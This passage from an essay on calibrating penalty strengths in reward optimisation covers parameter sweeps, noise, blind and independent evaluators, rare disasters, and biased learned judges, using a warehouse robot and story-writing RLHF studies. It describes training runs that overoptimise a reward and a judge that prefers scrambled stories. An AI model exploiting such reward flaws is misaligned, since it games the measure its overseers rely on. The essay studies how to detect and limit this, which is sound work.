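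Raising λ is also a crude way to prevent permanent harm, because it discourages reversible changes just as much. A distance measure such as relative reachability targets irreversible changes more selectively. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a large departure as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, instead of only penalizing it. A robot that asked before it scrapped shelving could get the information in time to use it.

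### Sweeps with a peak in the middle

The most direct evidence that a team's estimates are right is a sweep of penalty strengths in which results get worse both above and below the chosen value.

A sweep can miss the best value if its range is too narrow. To check for this, Omi and colleagues compare the best tenth of their runs with all their runs. If settings near the edge of the tested range are much more common among the best runs, better values may lie outside it. In their experiments, the two shares typically differed by only 0.1 percentage points, which suggests the range was wide enough. In the story-writing sweep by Raychev and colleagues, the lowest β tested did best, so an even lower one might do better.

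Noise can also produce a false peak. Suppose three penalty strengths are equally good and the team trains one model at each. The middle one will beat both its neighbours one time in three by luck. If the team runs the comparison three times, training new models each time, the chance that the middle one wins every time is 1 in 27.

Repeated runs can also reveal occasional failures. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) plots individual training runs and highlights some that overoptimized so badly that the methods under test could not recover them. If one run in ten goes wrong like this at some penalty strength, the team has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem with a single run. It would need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once. At 20 processor-hours each, those runs would take 580 processor-hours for one strength.

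### Evaluators who don't know the default

The evaluator should be independent of the reward, and it helps if the evaluator doesn't know which results come from the current setting. The warehouse manager could compare unlabelled layouts in random order. This prevents the manager from favouring 0.2 because it is the company's usual value, but the manager could still favour a layout because it looks like the old one.

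Two evaluators can disagree even if neither supplied the reward. Besides testing β, Raychev and colleagues compared models they had trained with a judge that answered directly to models they had trained with a judge that reasoned first. In two of these comparisons, their separate evaluator's ratings imply that it would prefer the direct-judge models' stories about 69 and 82 percent of the time. They later gave 40 pairs of stories from each comparison to a different language model, which preferred the direct-judge models' stories in 17 pairs (43 percent) and 25 pairs (63 percent).

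The second language model used different instructions, and 80 comparisons are too few to settle which evaluator was right. Raychev and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Both evaluators also came from the same family of models, which made them less independent. A team whose preferred β depends on one learned evaluator should at least check whether an unrelated one, or a group of people, would choose the same value.

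### Searches from both ends

A starting figure may influence engineers, as it did the students who played water commissioner. A team can check for this by having one group start with a very high λ and another with a very low one. Neither group should know the current value, and both should train from the same original model so that earlier settings don't affect the results.

Both groups also have to keep changing λ past the first acceptable result until the results get worse. In the warehouse, a group that lowers λ from 0.5 in steps of 0.1 sees the true value rise to 1.25 at 0.2 and fall to zero at 0.1. A group that raises λ from 0.05 in steps of 0.05 sees the true value reach 1.25 at 0.2 and fall to 1.2 at 0.25, so both groups choose 0.2.

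If the groups choose different values, there may be two peaks, or the results may be too noisy to tell neighbouring settings apart. If they choose the same value, the starting point probably didn't determine the answer, but a shared mistake still could have. For example, two groups that both score the robot by the proxy objective will agree on a penalty that is too weak. The search from below starts with the least restrained systems, so engineers should run it only where those systems can't do lasting damage.

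### Repeating the tests after a change

A good result for one system may not justify using the same setting after the system changes. Raychev and colleagues trained models of four sizes to write stories with the same β and reasoning judge. The two smallest reached their highest ratings near the end of the recorded training, while the second largest peaked at about step 320 and the largest at about step 130. A team that chose β and the training length for the smaller models, then used both for the largest, would have trained it far past its best point.

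Developers can plan to repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the reward, the baseline, the distance measure or the task. It is harder to know when a change outside the system calls for repeating them. For example, the warehouse might hire temporary staff who don't know the original layout, which would lower the best λ even though the robot hasn't changed.

### Rare disasters

Even careful, repeated sweeps provide little evidence about disasters that almost never happen. Suppose again that the staff confusion is known, so the warehouse gets 1.25 a month at λ = 0.2 and 0.94 at λ = 0.4. Suppose also that a fire would cost 10,000, and that the chance of one in any month is 1 in 10,000 at λ = 0.2 and 1 in 20,000 at λ = 0.4. After subtracting the expected cost of fires, the company gets 0.25 a month at λ = 0.2 and 0.44 at λ = 0.4, so the stronger penalty is better.

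A sweep would almost certainly favour the weaker penalty. If the company simulates 100 months at each strength, it has a 98.5 percent chance of seeing no fire. It will then choose 0.2, and all the tests above may support that choice.

Engineers can look for disasters more directly by testing a system and its penalty in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, as Lindner and colleagues recommend. Their example is a system that trades financial assets, which designers could run on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. A warehouse team could similarly simulate a fire breaking out during the busiest shift of the year.

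Such a test can show that a disaster is possible at a given λ, but not how often it would happen, which the team needs to know to calculate the best λ. In the earlier example with uncertain k, a one-in-a-thousand chance that k is 50 would raise the best λ from 0.2 to 0.4, about the same effect as the one-in-ten chance that k is 0.5. The team would have to decide whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a million without having seen the event.

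### Judging results far from the familiar

Disasters are easy to recognize, but a weak penalty produces more results that are merely strange, and these are harder to judge. People may have no settled view of a warehouse or a style of writing unlike any they have known. An evaluator may give a large departure a low score because it did real harm, or just because the evaluator is attached to the familiar.

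A sweep cannot distinguish these explanations, however many times a team repeats it. Suppose managers at two companies both score a layout with x changed aisles as 0.3x − 0.05x². At the first company the scores are accurate, and the best choice is three aisles, or λ = 0.33. At the second, the true value is 0.5x − 0.05x², but the manager subtracts 0.2 for every changed aisle because it is unfamiliar. The best choice there is five aisles, or λ = 0.2. Because the two managers' scores are identical at every λ, even a perfect sweep would lead both companies to choose 0.33.

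The second company could leave five aisles in place for a few months and ask its manager again. A higher score might mean the manager's attachment to the old layout has faded. But the staff would also have learned their way around by then, so the layout might really have become better. And if they never had a settled opinion about such layouts, working in one for months might have formed their opinion rather than revealed it.

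Learned judges have a similar problem. The separate evaluator in the story-writing sweep agreed with 79 percent of readers' votes on human stories, but Raychev and colleagues say this does not establish that its preferences are reliable on stories a model writes later in training. Nobody measured how often it was wrong on those. The researchers suggest comparing the evaluator with the model they trained it from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two agreed more on the later stories, the evaluator might be reverting to its original preferences where its training no longer helps. But they add that this would not show which stories people would prefer.

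Evidence about the direction of such errors is mixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier findings that language models score predictable text higher than people do, and that human preference data also favours familiar text. They had models from two 7-billion-parameter families judge 200 pairs of short stories at successive stages of training. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but it hardly changed their preference for predictable stories when they were asked which of a pair was better. The best estimate of any increase was below one percentage point, although the study couldn't rule out about five points for the pairs that differed most.

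When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked judges which of two texts was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic check with scrambled stories. One preferred the scrambled version to the original 87 percent of the time. A judge with this fault would reward some departures that no reader wants, and a sweep that relied on it could recommend too weak a penalty. A judge biased towards the familiar could lead to too strong a penalty, so a team can't correct for its judge's errors just by assuming that they favour the familiar.

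Asking people directly doesn't always help. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, the people who rate it may form a judgement from whichever feature stands out. If they have to give a rating when they are unsure, it may not express any preference, but it is still recorded in the data like any other rating.

Supporters of penalties can reply that this uncertainty is why a system should stay near the familiar, since nobody can check its results far from the baseline. But in the warehouse, uncertainty about k doesn't change the best λ if the average of k stays the same. Supporters therefore also need a reason to expect hidden harms to outweigh hidden benefits. Goodhart's law is one such reason, because hard optimization tends to find results that the reward overrates.

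Because of the same uncertainty, a team can't use a sweep to establish how strong the penalty should be. To show that a penalty isn't too strong, the team has to compare it with weaker ones, whose results evaluators are least able to judge. Evaluators may score those results too low because they are attached to the familiar, or too high because the system has found something they overrate.

A team can have good grounds for using some penalty without proof that its strength should be 0.2 rather than 0.4. It can extend what it knows gradually, by lowering the penalty slightly and having people compare a few hundred pairs of the new results. If the learned judge's scores still match their choices about as often as they did on familiar material, the team has some reason to trust the scores at that strength. But once people disagree with each other, or change their answers when asked again a week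 later, there is no longer a stable human judgement for the scores to match.
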